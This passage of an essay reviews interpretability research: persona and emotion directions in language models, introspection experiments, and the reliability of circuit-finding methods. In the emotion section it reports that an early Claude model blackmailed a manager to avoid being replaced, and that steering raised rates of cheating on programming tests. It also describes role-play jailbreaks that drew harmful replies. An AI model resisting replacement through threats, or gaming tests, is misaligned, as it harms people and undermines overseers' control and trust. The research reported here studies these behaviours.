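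A direction for a trait does not explain how the model computed the trait. The flattery vector doesn't show which attention heads detected that the user wanted praise, or which neurons used this to produce a compliment. If the flattering replies used to compute the vector were also longer, part of it will represent length.

### The Assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to whole characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, answering 240 questions under five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had taken on the role, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

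The main direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The models' ordinary replies, given without any role, were only 3% of the range from the consultants' end. But on each of the next nine directions, they were at least 27% of the range from either end. The team then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for ordinary replies minus the average for fully played roles.

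Steering along this axis changed the identity the models gave in their answers. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that an Alibaba Group laboratory had developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only if it has moved too far from the Assistant's end:

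new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 7, the formula leaves h unchanged.

They tested this on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, the models gave harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time with these jailbreaks, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without a jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. These results may be a little optimistic, because the team chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of test.

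Models can also leave the Assistant character without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted a reply's position on the axis well, but not how far it had moved since the previous reply, so the character seems to depend heavily on what the user has just said. A low position on the axis doesn't show which character has replaced the Assistant. For example, angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful replies.

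The axis partly exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base models, which have had only pretraining. When steered towards the Assistant, the base models completed "My job is to" more often with the work of a therapist or consultant and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful people described in the pretraining text, and added details such as being an AI.

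### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied emotion concepts, a subject closer to what people mean by an inner life. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties.

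The resulting vectors affect what Claude says it prefers. The team had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

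The vectors also affect behaviour. In one test, Claude plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. The researchers then added or subtracted a vector 5% as long as the typical residual vector, much shorter than the ones that made Qwen claim to be a smallpox virus.

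| Steering in the blackmail test | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering Claude towards either "sad" or "happy" reduced blackmail, so the effect isn't simply that bad feelings lead to bad behaviour. Strong steering towards "angry" made Claude reveal the affair to the whole company, so it no longer had anything to threaten the manager with.

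In another experiment, Claude had to write programs that could pass their tests only by cheating. The share of runs in which it cheated rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The text of the cheating runs could still read as calm and methodical, so its tone would not have revealed what was driving Claude's behaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any feeling. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether they even function like emotions. In people, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and its pattern in the brain varies from case to case. Claude's vectors change its output without any such reorganisation, and each vector is the same every time. That sameness is weaker evidence than it seems, because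 averaging 1,200 stories produces one fixed vector however much the stories vary.

The same vectors represent the emotions of whoever is speaking, whether the Assistant, the user or a character in a story. They mostly reflect the emotion in the passage Claude is currently reading or writing. The team looked for a signal that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation but didn't find a convincing one. Claude may instead use attention to retrieve earlier emotional information when needed.

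### What post-training changes

If the emotion concepts come from pretraining, post-training must affect when the model uses them. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion activations in Sonnet 4.5 and its base model just before each began a reply. The activations were broadly similar, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones, but post-training had strengthened "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened "playful" and "exuberant". When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

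The base model's output was already in the voice of an assistant here. Its reply to a question about being retired identified the speaker as an AI assistant created by Anthropic, so its pretraining text presumably included descriptions of such assistants or conversations with them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a clearer difference between the base and post-trained models. The team applied the J-lens to both while they read a message from a user who felt great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the post-trained model's words changed to "safely", "safe" and "maximum", while the base model's stayed the same.

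Something similar happened with nine messages that mentioned a death in passing. Both versions replied with sympathy, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared more strongly inside the post-trained model while it was still processing the message. The team suggests that a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it can use the word positions in the user's message to prepare the Assistant's response. This would help explain why a reply can address a user's situation from its first word.

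Post-training also seems to give the model an internal signal for departures from its usual character. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 other characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens just before its reply. They didn't appear when it answered as Claude, or in the base model. In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer, choosing an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared in the lens, although in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option.

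In the most striking example, the team told the base and post-trained models to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial. "Damn" also appeared, in 82% of trials with the post-trained model and 30% with the base model. The team hasn't shown that failing to suppress the concept caused this, and the instruction alone may be enough, so we can't yet conclude that "damn" expresses annoyance at having failed.

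### How Claude says it adds

A model that shows signs of self-monitoring may still be unable to describe its own workings. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but its attribution graph showed a different method. *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), a blog post about a physicist's video, presents this mismatch as showing that Claude lacks self-awareness.

One wrong explanation can't establish that much. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that people also make up explanations of their own behaviour. A correct explanation wouldn't have settled the matter either. If Claude had really added by carrying, it would have given the same explanation simply because that is how people explain addition.

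*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets stricter conditions. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier words. Finally, it must represent the state as its own, rather than just being pushed towards a word, though the paper tests this condition only indirectly. Making a model say "I am thinking about love" by activating "love" isn't enough to meet it.

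*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports mixed results from other approaches. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour was more accurate than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, so it seems to have used information the records lacked. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

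### Noticing an implanted concept

Lindsey solved this by putting a known state into the model. To get a vector for "bread", for example, one records the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for other words. Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a thought, added such a vector to the residual stream in some trials, and asked whether Claude detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

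Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when thoughts were injected at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials. Claude also described the injected thoughts vividly, for instance as standing out unnaturally, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details.

Later studies repeated the test on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 and also tried removing a direction that makes the model refuse requests. The table gives Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates at each model's best layer.

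| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | at most 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

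The open models detected injections much more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. The models name the right concept mainly because the injected vector makes them more likely to say that word.

An injection might also just make a model more likely to say "yes", as *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions. But at one setting that Lederman and Mahowald examined closely, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so a bias towards "yes" explains some of the reports but probably not all. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by having models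 identify which of ten tokens received the injection. Three smaller models did better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the researchers had selected the concepts because the models located them well.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injected thought from an odd prompt. In some trials they injected nothing and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B often called this an injection too. When given a choice between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, it did little better than guessing. A prompt about an obsession does change the model's activations, so a report that its state is unusual isn't wrong. But the reports don't show that the model can tell where the change came from.

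*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces part of how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector. Some features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates earlier features that suppress these later ones, which lets the model answer "yes". The base model has no such circuit and reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect injections appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies, not after training on good replies alone.

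Post-training therefore seems to create the ability and also to hide some of it, since removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection so much. The prompt also affects detection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection of earlier injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

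Models can be affected by something without reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a representation of pain, which changed the models' behaviour and remained readable where they formed their answers. The models could learn through training to name it perfectly, but without that training they reported it no more often than comparable injections, except in one case, where they reported it 2.2 percentage points more often.

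### Role-play, self-model or imitation

The simplest explanation is that a model only imitates human text. That accounts for Claude's claim that it carried the 1 and its vivid descriptions of injected thoughts, which resemble things people write. It explains the effect of the "desperate" vector less well, because the vector changed whether Claude cheated without making the text sound desperate. If this is imitation, the model is imitating the causes of human behaviour as well as the wording.

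Others think of the model as playing a character. Sofroniew and colleagues compare it to a novelist writing a character. This explains why the Assistant Axis also works in base models, why the emotion vectors apply to any speaker, and why steering or a distressed user can draw the model out of its usual role. It also explains the addition answer, since people would expect a helpful assistant to know the school method. The effects are still real if this is role-play, because the model does its work as that character.

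A third possibility is that post-training gives the model a fairly stable representation of itself. This best explains why "fictional" appears when Claude plays someone else, and why detecting injections depends on post-training. In Gemma, detection was also most reliable in the normal assistant role. But the representation can't be very stable if a few emotional messages can change it, and it evidently doesn't include how the model does addition.

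The last two accounts are compatible. The Assistant can be a character that the model assembled from people described in its training text, and post-training can still have given that character a special place in the network. The emotion vectors and the J-lens results are consistent in the same way. A concept such as danger can apply to anyone, while post-training makes the Assistant's assessment of danger appear before the user has finished the sentence.

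## Does changing an answer by altering neurons prove the explanation right?

Most explanations so far rest on interventions. Researchers change some activations, and when the answer changes as they predicted, they take this as evidence for the mechanism they proposed. Cammarata's essay for Goodfire describes a case in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who killed the hero's father. In an attribution graph for this answer, Goodfire found a group of 18 neurons related to the film. When the team removed the group, the model answered "Simba", the hero's name, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability was 0.91.

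We can conclude that Qwen's answer to this riddle depended on the 18 neurons, and that the change wasn't simply what happens when any 18 neurons are removed. We don't know whether all 18 mattered, whether another group would have had the same effect, or whether the group matters for other questions about the film. The comparison with random neurons is also fairly easy to pass, because Goodfire took the 18 from a graph of what contributed to the answer, whereas most neurons in a large model contribute almost nothing to any particular answer.

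The riddle takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. The new answer, "Simba", suggests that the model has lost only the second step, but many kinds of damage could produce it if models tend to give the intermediate answer whenever a two-step question goes wrong. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that small models typically make this kind of mistake without any intervention. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, they may answer "Denmark".

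### Neurons that mattered for every capital

Yavuz first tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capitals, each with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons that appeared to matter a lot and set their activations to zero. This cut the margin (the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's) by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing the chosen neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

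The effect of altering these neurons doesn't show that they help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with the ones they had on other capital questions, the margin changed by only about 1% or less. If the neurons had represented "Paris", inserting their values from a question with a different answer should have reduced the margin noticeably. Their activations, typically about 2.53 in size, differed by only about 0.12 from their average on the other questions. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the two options.

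So the neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and there is no evidence that this signal is about Paris in particular. It might reflect something all the questions share, such as the multiple-choice format, in which case replacing the neurons' values with those from similar questions would preserve it. Setting the neurons to zero moved them about twenty times as far as they normally vary, to values they would almost never take on these questions.

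The value a researcher substitutes for a neuron's activation therefore determines what the experiment tests. Setting the activation to zero tests whether the answer depends on the neuron being active at all. Replacing it with its average tests whether the answer depends on how the activation on this prompt differs from that average. Replacing it with its value from another prompt, which researchers call resampling, tests whether the answer depends on a difference between the two prompts.

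None of these is right for every purpose. Values from another question about a capital are suitable for explaining why a model chose "Paris" over "Stockholm". They are a poor choice for explaining why it named a capital at all, because they preserve the information that the question is about capitals. An average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the other half, its average is 5.

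Yavuz notes that Goodfire's team doesn't specify in its published account how it removed the 18 neurons. If the team set them to zero, the *Lion King* group might include neurons like those in the capitals experiment. A simple way to check would be to replace the group's activations with those from a riddle about a different film.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's second experiment was closer to Goodfire's. It used three small models and a set of two-step questions that each model could answer, including "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the first step, in this case the main character. This usually made the model rank the answer to the first step, such as "Simba", above the correct answer, while replacing the activations of 12 random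 neurons never did.

A group of 12 neurons has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. Switching the answer rarely required the full group, and for some questions a single neuron was enough. In many cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common could switch it.

| Model | Questions on which the full group switched the answer | Fewest neurons that switched the *Lion King* answer | Switched questions with two separate groups that each sufficed |
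|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Part of the difference between models may come from how confident they were. Suppose patching any one of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 1.8, patching any four neurons can switch the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into three separate groups that each switch it. If the lead is 4.8, switching the answer takes ten neurons, and any two groups of ten must share at least eight. This overlap makes some neurons look hard to replace, even though each neuron has the same effect in both cases.

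The results fit this pattern. Yavuz found separate groups for 13 of the 15 switched questions on which the lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs another test. Yavuz also identified the separate groups from logits alone, without checking what the models wrote. Yavuz generated text in only one case, using four small groups for the *Lion King* question in Qwen, and those groups all shared the same two neurons.

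Unlike the neurons in the capitals experiment, these were at least partly specific to their question. They had similar effects when Yavuz reworded it, but much weaker effects on other questions. Patching also raised the logit for the middle step while lowering the one for the correct answer. But inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question still removed most of the correct answer's lead in the typical case, so some of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than from adding information about "Simba".

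### When the rest of the network reacts

An ablation can also mislead because later layers calculate their contributions from the residual stream, so removing one component changes what later ones add. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer. When a researcher ablates it, a later head that was inactive starts to add 2. The logit falls by only 1, so the first head seems to have contributed a third of what it did.

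When researchers disable one part of a model, another part can take over its function, which is known as self-repair. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from earlier work on GPT-2. Some of its attention heads are largely inactive until researchers disable the heads that normally supply a person's name, and then they supply the name instead. Other researchers also saw replacements for whole layers and called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

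Ablating parts together can also hide the effects of those that cancel each other out. Suppose the correct answer has a lead of 4, because part A adds 4, part B adds 3 and part C subtracts 3. A researcher who thinks A is the circuit tests this by ablating B and C together. The lead stays at 4, so A's faithfulness is 1. With only B and C intact, the lead is 0, so the completeness score is also perfect. Yet ablating B alone would have cut the lead to 1, and ablating C alone would have raised it to 7.

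This is a particular danger when a program searches for the smallest circuit that works, because the program can leave out combinations of important parts whose effects cancel out. A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons has a huge number of such combinations.

### More than one circuit

In a very small network, researchers can check whether an explanation is the only one by listing every candidate. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did this for networks trained on toy tasks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They found that several circuits generally reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. For example, a unit whose activation is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for "true", but "or" if low stands for "true".

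Language models have far too many possible circuits to list, so Chen and colleagues used a program to find one circuit, then ran the program again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and a standard test in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. To test a circuit, they set every connection outside it to zero.

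Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the correct name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. They describe this overlap as close to chance. By their own figures, though, two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the actual overlap was about twice as large.

They also argue that the circuits operate side by side in the normal model, unlike the backup heads that become active only after damage. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When they removed the first circuit, the model chose the correct name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still contained all of the second circuit except the 96 shared connections. Either those few connections are crucial, or the many connections outside both circuits interfere once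 the first circuit is gone.

Further searches suggest that some shared connections do matter. Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits for the same task, which together used 7,382 connections. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 circuits, whereas 20 random selections of the same size would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 were enough to choose the correct name over 90% of the time, and just three of them were enough for 86.7%.

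Chen and colleagues argue that the model can do without any one of even these three connections. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two cut it to about 31%. When they barred the search from using the three connections, it could find good circuits only after they split the task by the order of the names, with "Mary and John" in one half and "John and Mary" in the other. The success of these circuits is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit that has to handle only one order can always choose the name in the same position, without working out who gave the apple.

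The experiments show that more than one circuit can succeed, but not that successful circuits have nothing important in common. Some of the variation comes from the search methods. One popular method scores connections with gradients, much like the scoring of neurons in a frozen network. It found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task. Another method's results depended on the order in which it examined the attention heads.

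### Redundancy or coincidence

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the model's preference for an answer is roughly a sum of contributions, different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same total. Thirty parts have more than a billion subsets. If the possible totals range from 0 to 100 and a researcher can tell them apart to within 0.001, there are about 100,000 distinguishable totals. On average, more than 10,000 subsets share each one. The totals don't even have to match closely, because the model gives the same answer as long as that answer still scores highest.

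They still think circuits are meaningful, and they see each one as one of many valid ways for the model to do the task, all of which exist together. Other research supports the view that models contain real redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several readable paths, and Llama's arithmetic also relies on many small contributions. If 30 neurons contribute and any 20 are enough, the existence of many sufficient groups is a fact about the model. A researcher who finds one of these groups has made a true discovery, and is wrong only to call it the only mechanism.

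But the mathematical argument doesn't require this sort of redundancy. Two sets of contributions can reach the same total even if one consists of parts that have little to do with the question and happen to add up. If the groups are redundant, each should contain parts with understandable roles and keep working on new prompts of the same kind. A coincidental group would have no particular reason to do either. So we can't tell from a circuit's success on one set of prompts whether it is redundant or coincidental.

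### One circuit for several mechanisms

A circuit can also be too general. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks and searched for one circuit to cover both. One task was addition, and the other gave the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asked what one of the boxes contained.

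In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit found for each task alone was almost useless for the other. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit had 0.12 on addition. But the circuit found for the mixture of both tasks had 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as good as the separate circuits or better. It mostly combined their connections, with only 2% coming from neither. Someone who saw only the high scores might have mistaken it for a single mechanism that the model uses for both tasks.

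The researchers knew that they had mixed two tasks. The same mixing could happen by accident if a model handles some examples of a task differently from others. To check for this, Rai and colleagues made several versions of each of four tasks, for instance by adding people to a sentence or asking about a different box. They then tested whether a circuit for one version worked on another, comparing 136 pairs of versions across three models.

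In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one did, and in 7, neither did. When only one works, it may mean that one circuit belongs to a more general mechanism that covers both versions, or that the two mechanisms partly overlap. Rai and colleagues counted a circuit as failing if it scored lower than the other version's own circuit by more than random variation would explain, so not every failure was large. One of the large failures was in Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

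The results varied by task. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked on all the other versions of that task in all three models, as expected if the models use induction heads for every version. For other tasks, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections contribute to each answer, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat these groups as hypotheses that need testing.

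These findings are also relevant to the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement. We don't know how well it would work on sentences that don't fit its four templates, or whether the model uses the same mechanism for them.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

If circuits are hard to identify because a model has so many connections, one solution is to train a model with fewer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

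They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well when all the other nodes were fixed at their average activations. A node could be a neuron, a single number used by an attention head, or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

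The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the nodes in their circuits, the model did much worse on the tasks.

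This explanation of a model's behaviour is about as clear as one could ask for, but the models it comes from are extremely inefficient to train and run. The team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A method for linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one has produced only preliminary results.

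In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication with models trained on simple stories. Most of the main results held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and the circuits looked understandable. The researcher then tested whether the circuits showed what the models actually do.

One task was to continue phrases such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. The researcher changed the correct continuation to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a pattern no ordinary story would teach a model. The pruning program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version needed about 10 nodes for a similar result, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

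The program had only chosen which nodes to keep, without changing the remaining weights, and this was enough to make the model do something it had never learned. A circuit that performs a task well may therefore be something the search created. This could be true even when the full model can do the task, because the full model might do it in another way.

Several circuits differed from the full model in this way. In one, a node had negative activations for women's names, while in the full model it had positive activations for men's names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. One attention head normally attended to the name to choose the pronoun. In the circuit, it attended equally to all the tokens, which worked only because the remaining nodes supplied almost no information except at the name.

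The circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. In one task, the model was given a sentence about two people and had to refer to the first as "him" or "her". The program searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman. In these sentences, a circuit can get the right pronoun from the first person's name, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. But many of the 77 successful searches produced a circuit that almost always failed on same-gender sentences, as the second method would.

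The final normalisation may explain part of the problem. Suppose the full model's residual vector has a length of 100 and contains 20 units in the direction that favours the right word. A circuit might supply only 2 of those units, but if it leaves out enough else to cut the vector's length to 10, rescaling gives the same result. When the researcher fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scale made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

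The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI had set them to their averages. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits but required about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. So the criticism doesn't show that OpenAI's particular circuits are wrong. It is a criticism of how the program looked for circuits, not of sparse training.

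### Harder tests

A nonsense task is a useful check on any method for finding circuits. If the method can explain behaviour that doesn't exist, its explanations of real behaviour are less credible. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using an example from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that was standard at the time found activity that seemed to relate to the emotions in the pictures, because it involved so many comparisons that some were bound to show a match by chance.

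Meloux and colleagues report that many interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, to say how uncertain it is, and to compare it with specific alternatives. For the *Lion King* neurons, the alternatives might be that the group supports any two-step question or that it supports any question about a film.

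Yavuz proposes more immediate steps. A demonstration should include a content-matched control, such as activations from other questions of the same type, as well as random neurons. It should also report how small a group is enough to change the answer and how large the answer's lead was initially. Testing every subset is practical for 12 neurons, but 18 would require 262,144 tests, and it would be impossible for the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit.

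Larger circuits need a different approach, in which researchers ablate a random selection of the parts outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. In the earlier example, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3, so their effects cancel only if both stay or both go. If a program removes each with a probability of one half, it will remove just one of them half the time, and the lead will rise to 7 or fall to 1. These changes show that the proposed circuit, part A alone, leaves out something important.

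A stricter version uses an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging ablation outside the circuit. Here it would remove B and keep C. The adversary needs limits, because in a large network it could also break a correct circuit by combining many small, meaningless effects. One solution is to make it choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't tailor them to each prompt.

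Interventions are also more convincing when they produce a specific new answer. Many kinds of damage might turn "Scar" into "Simba", but damage alone would be very unlikely to make Claude answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas question, as replacing "Texas" with "California" did. That result doesn't show that the Dallas circuit was complete, or that Claude uses it for every question about capitals. The February replication's author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because simplifying a graph doesn't involve searching directly for whatever gives the right output. This expectation needs testing too, especially on prompts for which a graph's prediction might be wrong.

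One such prediction concerned an OpenAI sparse model that had to decide whether a list in a program should end with one closing bracket or two. According to the explanation, an attention head marks every opening bracket and then averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. If the explanation was right, the model should fail to recognise long nested lists. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model, with no nodes removed, and it made the predicted mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it as well.

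## How much has been explained, and what can a partial explanation support?

The bracket circuit passed a demanding test, but it explains one small decision in a small model. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into a commercial model for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

That estimate is rough because the team chose the prompts and judged for itself what counted as satisfying. A prompt could count if its graph revealed something interesting, even if most of the mechanism stayed unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues write that even their best cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph covers a single token, so a 300-word reply would need several hundred graphs.

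### Different measures of coverage

Another approach is to count concepts. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Those features would represent about 3% of the concepts. The share may be closer to 1% without dead features, which made up 65% of the largest dictionary. The billion is a guess, and feature splitting may mean there is no fixed total.

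Other figures measure neurons, tasks or lost performance.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which a graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter | How the model handles the rest, and most of the mechanism in the successful cases |
| Concepts found as features in Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 million of perhaps a billion | How the model computes and combines them |
| Neuron poles with one main job in Qwen3-32B | About 90% | How the neurons work together |
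| Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B that 200 neurons can reproduce | Nearly all, on four sentence templates | Other sentences, and why the model predicts a verb at all |
| Training compute that would match GPT-4 running on an SAE's reconstruction | A tenth of GPT-4's | Which abilities the reconstruction damages |

These figures can't be averaged or multiplied into one score, because they are shares of different things. Someone could label every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain its answer to a single prompt. It is also possible to explain one answer well when most neurons have no label.

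Even a single measure can mislead if it treats all contributions as equally informative. Lindsey and colleagues describe many of the features in their graphs as "boring". On addition problems, for example, some features represent only that the text is mathematical, and others make any number more likely. Suppose 100 units of contribution favour "95" as the answer to 36 + 59, but 80 of them would favour any number and only 20 favour 95 in particular. Explaining the 80 would cover most of the total without explaining why the model answered 95 rather than another number, such as 96.

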